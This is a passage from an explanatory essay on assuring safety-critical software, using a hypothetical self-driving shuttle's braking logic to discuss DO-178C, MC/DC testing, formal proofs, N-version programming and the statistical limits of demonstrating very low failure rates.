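Now a child runs from the pavement towards the road, twelve metres ahead, which leaves the shuttle enough room to stop. She is not in its path yet, so A is true, B and C are false, and the shuttle does not brake. This is test 3, and the software passes it. The team should have required the shuttle to brake for anyone who will be in its path by the time it gets there. But neither the requirements nor the code includes that condition, so the code has no branch for it and the tests still reach 100 per cent coverage.

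MC/DC helps with vague requirements. Developers have to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how well those tests cover the code. If the requirements are too general to produce a test for every branch, coverage falls short and the team has to add detail. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no requirement calls for. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby reports the view that the real purpose of MC/DC is to force people to write detailed requirements. He also warns that naive automatic test generation can achieve full MC/DC with tests that detect very few errors. A company that met the criterion this way would lose most of its benefit.

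### The airliners' record

Defenders of DO-178C point to its results. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) cite 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly thirty years of experience with the standard and its predecessor, DO-178B. They write that in that time nobody has ascribed a hull loss (an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair) in passenger service to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the present fleet accumulates a billion flight hours in a little over twelve years.

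Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits ground proximity warning systems, which depend on software, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

The claim about hull losses leaves out accidents in which software correctly implemented a dangerous requirement, such as the one at Warsaw and the two 737 MAX crashes. Daniels and Tudor discuss these openly and add an Airbus A320 that ran off a runway in São Paulo in 2007. One of its thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot moved only one lever into reverse. The requirements allowed neither reverser to deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the weak point and that the standard has served its purpose of getting them implemented. That is a fair defence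 of DO-178C, but complying with the standard does not protect passengers from dangerous requirements.

The claim also excludes accidents that injured people without destroying the aircraft. Rushby knew of one such accident involving software, with serious injuries, and of several lesser incidents. He found some of the flaws so egregious that he wondered how they could have passed DO-178B. The flaws aren't always easy to classify. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes the 2005 Boeing 777 upset near Perth to tests that did not consider all possible inputs, while Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, cites it as an example of software built to the wrong requirements.

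Some faults are discovered without an accident. If an aircraft type in service has an unsafe fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it. AIN's *AD Affects Honeywell NZ-2000s* (2007) describes a directive, affecting 234 business jets, about an error in flight management software that could suddenly shift the aircraft's computed position without alerting the crew. Operators first had to add a corrective procedure to the flight manual, while Honeywell hoped to have a solution by late summer and to retrofit the fleet by the end of the year. This case shows that a serious error can get through approval and into hundreds of aircraft, and that the system for correcting it can work, but a single directive doesn't show how common such errors are.

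It is also hard to know how much of the good record is due to DO-178C. Rushby and Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, mention other possible reasons:

- Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and the lessons find their way into later standards.
- New airliners resemble old ones, and big changes come ten or twenty years apart.
- Few companies make these systems, most have long experience, and aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with them.
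- Manufacturers test complete systems on a massive scale, although they take no credit for it under DO-178B.
- Pilots step in when automation fails, as they did near Perth.

Some of these may be weakening. Rushby worries about outsourcing to companies with no tradition of safety work, and Daniels about crews becoming less able to cope when automation fails. The shuttle would lack several of them from the start. It has no driver to step in, and nobody has twenty years of experience with earlier shuttles of the same kind.

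### From a grade to a number

The critics accept that the record is impressive, but doubt that much can be inferred from it about the next program. In the early 1990s Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, summed up the thinking behind DO-178B roughly as follows: the failure rate must be very low, nobody can demonstrate that it is, so certifiers will use some other method that isn't good enough. Some readers called this a caricature. About twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message. They still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Users of IEC 61508 had not even agreed on what reliability they could claim for software because it was developed by the methods for a given SIL.

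DO-178C states, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The dispute is about whether this matters.

Regulators use the levels as if they were related to failure rates. Level B adds seven objectives to Level C, and regulators accept it for failures that must be a hundred times rarer. Level A adds two more objectives and twelve more independent checks, which are supposed to be enough for failures that must be a hundred times rarer still. Rushby asked how the additions could justify such differences, using the slightly different counts in DO-178B, and found MC/DC particularly puzzling. Tests that measure a failure rate have to resemble real use, whereas developers choose MC/DC tests to exercise the code.

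There is very little data on defect rates at the different levels. Daniels found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, or of any difference between the levels. He does cite Andy German's report on automated analysis of the avionics software in the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. The programming language seemed to matter more. Programs in C had consistently high anomaly rates, while those in SPARK, a form of Ada, had one anomaly per 250 lines. But Levels A and B differed by only one objective under DO-178B, so a large difference would be unlikely, and the comparison doesn't show how Level A compares with Level D.

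Even a good count of faults would not give a failure rate. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) cites Adams's study of large IBM systems, which found that more than 60 per cent of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing hundreds of these faults would improve a program's reliability far less than removing a single fault that shows up every week.

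Daniels and Tudor regard nearly thirty years of service as sufficient evidence for the standard. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that this is a statistical argument, but a vague one. To make it properly, a defender would have to show that most certified systems met the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and that DO-178B or C was the reason. The defender could then estimate the probability that the next system will meet it too. Even the first step is difficult. Littlewood cites an after-the-fact estimate by Shooman of about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for each aircraft system, which is a hundred times the catastrophic limit, although not every failure would be catastrophic.

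Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software to Level D. A second team would verify the same software to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Both teams would record their effort and the defects they found. This would show which defects verification to each level finds and how much effort it takes, though not how often the remaining defects cause failures. Daniels wants this evidence because companies are under pressure to cut costs, and if nobody knows why the standard works, someone may drop a part that matters.

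The critics are right that no measured relation links Level A to the 10⁻⁹ figure. Littlewood and Strigini still consider strict development a reasonable way to achieve good results and a valid part of an argument for safety.

### Possibly perfect software

Rushby's way of reconciling the two sides builds on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and Bertolino. A program is perfect in this sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stronger than correctness because the program is judged against what the requirements should have been. The shuttle's braking decision, for example, is correct but not perfect.

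No one can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task using the same methods. The probability of perfection is the proportion of those programs that are perfect. More reviews and more independent checks would plausibly increase this proportion, but it is hard to see why they would produce any particular number of failures per hour.

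The probability of perfection also puts a limit on the probability of failure. A perfect program never fails, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Rushby uses this formula to compare two industries. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and ask for enough realistic testing to show that the second is below a set limit, typically one in a thousand demands. If they accepted that modest assurance work reduces the first factor to 0.1, testing would only have to show one in a hundred, which takes about a tenth as many tests. Aviation in effect sets the second factor to 1 and relies entirely on the first.

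A low failure rate and a low probability of imperfection have very different implications over the life of a fleet. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours in total, software that fails at a steady rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour will fail about ten times. Software with a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect will most likely never fail, even if the fleet flies ten times as long.

Rushby also made a rough estimate of what DO-178B achieves. From the known incidents, he put the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He thought it plausible that testing whole systems keeps the second factor below 10⁻³. Together, these figures imply a probability of about 10⁻⁴ that Level A software is imperfect.

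This seems optimistic for large programs. Littlewood reports that the UK Ministry of Defence estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults per thousand lines in the C-130J's software, and says that even safety-critical industries regard one fault per thousand lines as first class. If faults were scattered at random at the C-130J's rate, a 500-line program would have about an even chance of containing none (e⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.5), and a 10,000-line program would have less than one chance in a million (e⁻¹⁴). In practice faults cluster, so the true chances are better, but it is hard to see how they could reach 9,999 in 10,000.

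The idea works best for small programs, and Rushby mainly has in mind simple monitors that guard more complicated software (see the section on system designs). Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practice is evidence for perfection rather than for a specific failure rate. But the probability of perfection is still an expert's judgement, and there is little data to check it against.

### What a proof covers

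Formal verification is the most direct attempt to make software perfect. Engineers write the requirements in a mathematical language, and tools construct or check a proof that the program meets them for every possible input.

Daniels and Tudor give an example of a fault that testing can easily miss. A program counts its runs in a variable with a maximum value of 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter goes back to zero and the output is wrong. A team could test it for weeks and find nothing. Someone trying to prove that the counter never exceeds its limit would find the problem straight away.

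A supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but must not miss an error of the kind it checks for. Airbus and Dassault have used formal verification in place of some testing. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that this was worthwhile for both companies because it made maintenance easier and saved time on work they had to repeat. Employees of both companies helped write the paper.

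Daniels and Tudor also describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick. Researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions, then had three people check them, each using a different method: human review, a commercial verification tool, and a formal tool called Modelworks. All three found all 48 errors. Modelworks also revealed one that nobody had planted, and it took 60 to 80 per cent less time. However, Tudor's company makes Modelworks, and with only one person per method, it is hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of its user. The trial is some evidence that formal tools save time, but it can't show that they find more of the planted errors, since every method found them all.

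Proving an entire program correct has taken far more work. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code, and took about twenty person-years, including work on the tools. Windows XP, which Littlewood puts at 35 million lines, is about four thousand times as large as seL4.

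The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly. Every proof has assumptions of this sort. Rushby sets aside the possibility that the original requirements are wrong, and ranks what remains:

1. The formal version of the requirements may not mean what the engineers intended. Rushby considers this the main danger. When researchers used tools to check a number of specifications in a notation called Z, including some from industry, they found flaws in most of them.
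2. The proof may not reach all the way to the running program. It may treat a square root as exact, for instance, when the computer rounds it.
3. The proof tool may be faulty. Newcomers to the field worry about this most and Rushby least, because he knows of no false result from a major tool that anyone went on to use in a larger project.

He thinks that, with enough care, an assessor could put the first two at about one in 10,000 each and the third at one in 100,000. These are personal judgements. Checking them would require knowing how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records this.

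Engineers can reduce the third risk by having a complicated program search for the proof and a much simpler one check it. The core of one checker, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines of code. With a reliable checker, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, so a language model could do much of the work that made seL4 expensive. The main danger on Rushby's list would remain, because the checker can't verify that what was proved is what the engineers meant.

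### Is it the right problem?

In 1996 Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, admitted that he had overestimated the world's need for proofs. He and others had expected programmers to welcome formal methods as programs became larger and more critical. Instead, good management, testing and generous safety margins had made ordinary software fairly reliable, and the problem his research addressed had proved not very serious in practice.

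Rushby concludes from aircraft incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. If so, proving the code correct against those requirements would not have prevented the failures. The same applies to a shuttle whose requirements tell it to brake only when a person is in its path or right in front of the bumper. A proof would establish beyond doubt that the software follows this rule, but the shuttle would still not brake any earlier for a child running towards the road.

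But a proof can be useful even if the requirements are uncertain. Whatever a program is for, it shouldn't divide by zero or write outside its own memory, and a sound tool can rule out such faults throughout the code. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks drivers, the programs that connect Windows to devices such as printers. Daniels credits such tools with a dramatic fall in Windows crashes, most of which came from faulty drivers written by other companies, but he gives no figures.

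Engineers can also use formal tools on the requirements themselves. These tools cannot ensure that requirements are complete, though Daniels and Tudor say they can. A tool can check that the requirements specify an outcome for every combination of A, B and C, and the braking decision would pass, since it covers all eight. A better approach is to try to prove something that ought to follow from the requirements, which Rushby calls challenging the specification. The shuttle team could try to prove that the shuttle never hits a pedestrian it detected in time to stop. The attempt would fail, and the tool might produce the running child as a counterexample, provided the team's model allows pedestrians to move.

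## Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Running the finished system and counting its failures measures how often it fails, which neither strict development nor proof can do. This works well for a limit of one failure in a thousand hours, but testing to the limits that apply to airliners would take centuries, even with a whole fleet.

### How long a test has to last

A program does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs in the same state. It can still have a failure rate, because nobody knows when it will next receive inputs that it mishandles, so its failures look random to an observer.

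Suppose the shuttle's braking function fails at a constant rate. If that rate is L per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−Lt). The team wants to claim that the real rate is no higher than L, so it runs the shuttle for t hours and sees no failures. A shuttle worse than L could have passed the same test by luck, with a probability of at most e^(−Lt). To have confidence C in the claim, the team has to bring that probability down to 1 − C:

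e^(−Lt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / L

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test has to last about 3/L hours. For 99 per cent confidence, it has to last about 4.6/L hours.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (weak end of SIL 2) | 3 million | 15 years with fifty shuttles |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (weak end of SIL 3) | 30 million | 150 years with fifty shuttles |
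| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic failures of airliner systems) | 3 billion | 1,000 years with a thousand airliners |

As before, each shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year and each airliner flies for 3,000. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, contains the same arithmetic. It lists 3 billion hours of operation as the amount needed to qualify existing software for the strict end of SIL 4 at 95 per cent confidence.

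A shuttle whose real failure rate was a tenth of the SIL 3 limit would still have about a one in four chance of failing such a test, which requires 30 million hours without a failure (1 − e⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.26). After a failure, the team would repair the fault, and the repaired program would be a new program with no test record. Passing the test would support the claimed failure rate only for the same hardware and conditions of use, and only if somebody noticed every failure.

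Daniels and Tudor reject the whole calculation because they don't accept that software has a constant failure rate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

The formula works fairly well for a single copy. It would allow a claim of no more than one failure in about 11,700 hours, and the program fails about once in 35,000. The formula becomes misleading when someone adds up the hours of many copies. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours between them, enough to meet the SIL 3 limit, and would then all fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each tells us little about what happens in the second hour.

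Their objection to trusting the results of long tests is a good one, but it does not make the tests shorter. If the failure rate changes over time, testers need more data than the formula requires.

### Waiting for failures and repairing them

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

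The target failure rate is ten times stricter per hour than the usual one for airliners, but even at the airliner rate, testers would have to run ten copies for 11,000 years to expect a single failure. They would need to see three failures, not one, to distinguish this system from one ten times worse with small chances of error in either direction. At the stricter target, that would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

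In practice, testers repair a fault when they find it. Statisticians can account for these repairs with a reliability growth model, fitting a curve to the times between successive failures to estimate the reliability of the latest version. If the trend is clear enough, it might replace some of the hours of testing that would otherwise be needed.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs in an earlier NASA experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. To meet the ten-hour target, a computer that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000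 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The waits between failures grow because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with the test record of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They saw the same diminishing returns in their other data. They argue that a better model would not help, because there are too few failures to learn from.

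Most of these models also assume that repairs work. A bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the new version for a long time without a failure, so the 3/L calculation applies again.

### Systems slow enough to test

Hours of testing matter only because inputs arrive during them. If a system handles few inputs, and a computer can run through them quickly, testers can fit centuries of use into a short time. Butler and Finelli worked this out for their ten-hour target, with each test taking a tenth of a second:

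| Inputs the system handles in use | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten a second | 1.1 million years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 32 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

Flight controls are at the top of this table, and so is our shuttle, whose cameras supply new images many times a second. Butler and Finelli add that the lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computing for each input and someone or something has to check every answer.

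Emergency shutdown systems suit this kind of testing best because they rarely have to act. At the time Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software in nuclear plants. By the same formula, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence.

Computers are now fast enough to run millions of tests on some software in minutes. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Claiming a failure probability of one in a million with 99 per cent confidence takes 4.61 million tests, which a machine with 32 such cores would finish in under eight minutes. If the software's only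 inputs are three eight-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals, the same machine could try all 134 million combinations in less than four hours.

Ashmore thinks even a rough figure is worth having. He gives the example of a function that either software or a mechanical part can provide if the other fails. If engineers enter an absurdly low failure rate for the software in their fault tree, as some do, the pair looks perfect and they spend their money improving something else. If they enter a realistic rate of one in a hundred, they may find that the pair is the weakest point.

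His method requires a test computer that behaves like the real one, tests that cover situations in the same proportions as in real use, and a second program that produces the correct answers. In Ashmore's system, that second program was an executable version of the specification. If the specification leaves out a case, as the shuttle's requirements leave out the running child, the tests will not reveal the omission.

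### Three programs and a vote

Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by using several of them and comparing their outputs. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run at the same time, and the system uses the majority output.

Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each run once a second and fail on one input in a million. Any of three pairs could fail together, so if failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 3 × 10⁻¹². At 3,600 inputs an hour, the system fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one program fails no more than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million failure-free inputs, or 35 days. A few months of testing therefore seem to establish a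 failure rate that would take tens of thousands of years to establish by testing the whole system directly.

Unless we assume that the three programs fail independently, the same test results are compatible with a very wide range of system failure rates. If the programs never fail on the same input, the system's failure rate is zero. Butler and Finelli put the upper end of the range at about 10⁻² per hour, assuming that the system fails whenever any one program does. The worst case is about half that, because two programs must fail together to outvote the third, but a factor of two hardly matters in a range that spans so many powers of ten.

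### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set could have filtered out shared faults.

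The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been joint failures on about 126 inputs. The observed count was a hundred standard deviations above that prediction, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

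Four programmers made the mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in theory but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been through an earlier experiment. If one good programmer gets a difficult case wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too.

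Algirdas Avizienis, the main advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process "casual" and said the task was small, the testing was inadequate, and a proper development method would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-language study, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

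Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that nobody had tested the six-language programs for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough to show independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested twenty programs developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and had also rejected independence. The programs in the 1986 experiment had failed less often than those in the other experiments that reported failure rates.

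Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, though they acknowledged some limits. Their programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and they made no claim about other applications. They also never claimed that voting was useless. In their data, groups of three programs failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the average for one program. That was still about 37 times the rate expected if the programs had failed independently, which was about 0.000001.

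Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

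Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. That makes a reasonable case for the method in ordinary software, where extra versions are now cheap to write. But if a group chosen in advance has no failures in a million inputs, the result supports only a claim that its failure rate is below three per million. At one input a second, that limit is about one failure in a hundred hours.

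The European aviation regulator and the FAA still disagree about dissimilar software, meaning separately written programs. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator does not accept strict development as the only protection against an error that disables all flight controls at once, and has encouraged dissimilar software. They argue that its position rests on a draft it never formally issued and on research papers that don't support that position. The section on system designs covers what redundancy can achieve when engineers don't assume independence.

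### Why no experiment can settle it

The best modern teams, using the best methods, may write programs that fail independently, but Butler and Finelli show that an experiment could not confirm this at the very low failure rates that matter.

If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If joint failures actually happened ten times in 100 million hours, the estimate based on independence would be wrong by a factor of more than three, but testers would have to wait more than a thousand years for a reasonable chance of seeing even one. A year of testing without a joint failure would show only that such failures occur less often than about once in a few thousand hours.

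Knight and Leveson could get a result because less reliable programs fail together often enough to study. But results about such programs are not evidence about programs a million times more reliable. An experiment can therefore refute the assumption that programs fail independently, and several have, but it can't establish that assumption at very low failure rates. The same applies to any more subtle model of how programs fail together. Engineers would have to test many sets of programs for over 100,000 years each to check the model at the failure rates they need.

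Butler and Finelli saw only two options and disliked both. Regulators could relax their requirements to a level that tests can demonstrate, or give up on measuring whether systems meet them.

### What other evidence can add

Assessors don't have to rely on testing alone. They also know who developed a system, by what methods and with what success in the past. Littlewood and Strigini went through the main kinds of evidence to find out what each can support:

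| Evidence | What it can support | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| t hours of operation without a failure | An even chance of another t hours without one | Nobody can run the test for long enough |
| A record of failures and repairs | A prediction of a modest failure rate | Later repairs remove ever rarer faults |
| n successful projects out of n with the same method | A chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one succeeds | Few such projects exist, and nobody can measure how similar they are |
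| Several programs and a vote | Some improvement over one program | Nobody knows how often they will fail together |
| Proof | Agreement between the program and a formal description | The description may not match the world |
| Small changes to a trusted product | At best, slightly more than people already trusted | A small change to software can have large effects elsewhere |

The first row assumes an assessor who starts with no opinion about the system. To have even odds that the system will run for a billion hours without a failure, that assessor must first see it run for a billion hours without one. Other evidence can justify a more favourable starting point, but as the target grows relative to the length of the test, the conclusion soon depends almost entirely on that starting point. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the assessor must already believe that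 the system meets the target before the test begins.

The third row shows why a good development record is a weak basis for such a belief. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next project fails is still one in twelve. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 998 successes. A "success" here is a system that actually has the very low failure rate, which the developers could confirm only after enormous amounts of use.

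Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They argued that such systems may be reliable, but that nobody can know this in advance. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

They also considered the airliner target reasonable. A thousand aircraft flying for thirty years accumulate about 90 million hours, so a critical system that just meets the target has roughly a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophic failure somewhere in that fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems. They suggested designing the surrounding system to rely less heavily on the software, as the British nuclear guidelines did.

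### How many miles without a death

Road traffic is much more dangerous than air travel, so one might expect a self-driving car to have an easier test. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the calculation to cars for the RAND Corporation. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. The number of miles a self-driving fleet needs without a death, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse, is

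n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

For very small L, ln(1 − L) is almost exactly −L, so this is the earlier formula with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

At that speed, the human rate is one death in about 3.7 million hours, which is more than 200 times the airliner limit. That isn't a very low failure rate in the sense used here, but a company with a hundred cars still couldn't demonstrate it before selling them.

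The calculation also assumes a perfect record, but a real fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. If the fleet were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck. The same paper criticises the normal approximation behind such figures as inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

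The number of test miles required depends on the benchmark. Driverless Future, a blog, counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile. Excluding them lowers the human fatality rate and so lengthens the test. A robotaxi that stays on city streets in good weather needs a benchmark based on human driving in the same conditions.

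Rates of less serious events are much easier to measure. Police recorded about 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that it matches human drivers on those measures. These measures are useful, but the causes of minor crashes may differ from the causes of fatal ones. A car that is rarely hit from behind could still be bad at detecting people on unlit roads.

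In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the better question is how much driving it adds to those reasons. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to answer that question, and the next section explains the method and the evidence from fleets in service.

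### Can simulation supply the hours?

If real-world testing is too slow, the team can try simulation. A thousand computers, each simulating the street at ten times real speed, would complete the 30 million hours required for the SIL 3 limit in about four months.

The team could save more time by skipping the hours in which nothing happens. Knight and Leveson made a similar argument about their radar program. Each of their million inputs represented an unusual event, and if such an event occurs every ten minutes, the experiment covered about twenty years of use. For the shuttle, suppose that someone steps into its path once every ten hours. One dangerous failure in ten million hours is then one in a million encounters, so the team needs three million encounters without a failure. If each one takes ten seconds to simulate, the thousand computers will finish overnight.

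This is a huge saving, and it does find faults. If the simulated shuttle hits a pedestrian, engineers can recreate the situation on a test track with a dummy and see whether the real shuttle hits it too. They can run a hundred versions of the scene that differ only in the pedestrian's speed. They can also rerun every earlier scene each time someone changes the software, which no test fleet could do.

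To support a claim about failure rates, the simulated encounters must also resemble the real ones in kind and in proportion. Suppose that in one real encounter in 10,000, a low sun shines off a wet road behind the pedestrian, and the shuttle fails to detect the pedestrian in a tenth of these cases. That is one failure in 100,000 encounters, ten times the limit. If nobody put wet roads and low sun into the simulator together, it will produce three million perfect stops, and running it for longer would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

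Boeing's simulator test of MCAS had the same weakness, since it left out the warnings that came with the sensor fault.

The team can check its simulator by comparing its results with track results for the same tests. If they agree in all 300 tests, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence that they disagree in no more than one case in a hundred. That is a decent result for braking distances, but far from one in a million. The track tests also include only situations that someone thought of.

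Butler and Finelli's warning about models also applies to simulators, since a simulator is a model. There is little reason to believe that a model that is accurate for common failures is also accurate for very rare ones, and very rare failures happen too seldom to check the model against them.

Littlewood and Strigini use what they call assumption coverage to include this doubt in the calculation. The assessor estimates how often the model's assumptions will be false and, to be cautious, counts every such case as a failure. If, once in a thousand hours, the shuttle meets a situation that the simulator misrepresents, this method can't support a failure rate below one in a thousand hours, however many simulated hours the team adds. The team could support a lower rate by showing, outside the simulator, that the shuttle handles most of these situations safely. To rely on the simulator alone for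 the SIL 3 limit, it would have to show that such situations arise less than once in ten million hours, which would take 30 million hours on the street.

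## What can be claimed from operating experience

Suppose fifty shuttles run for a total of 200,000 hours in a year without a dangerous failure. By the test-time formula, this supports a claim of no more than one dangerous failure in about 67,000 hours, which is 150 times too weak for SIL 3. But the formula leaves out what the team knew beforehand from analysing the hazards, adding a second brake circuit and verifying the software. Bayesian statistics offers a way to take that work into account.

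### How safe operation changes a belief

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities using operating experience. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the shuttle fails once in 10,000 hours or once in a million. The chance of running for 20,000 hours without a failure is 14 per cent (e⁻²) at the higher rate and 98 per cent at the lower. After such a run, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50 per cent to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.14), or about 88 per cent.

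"Confidence" means different things in the test-time formula and in Bayesian analysis. In the formula, it depends on how unlikely a bad system is to pass the test. For a Bayesian, 95 per cent confidence means a 95 per cent probability that the system meets the limit, given the prior and the test results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call these meanings radically different, although people base decisions on both.

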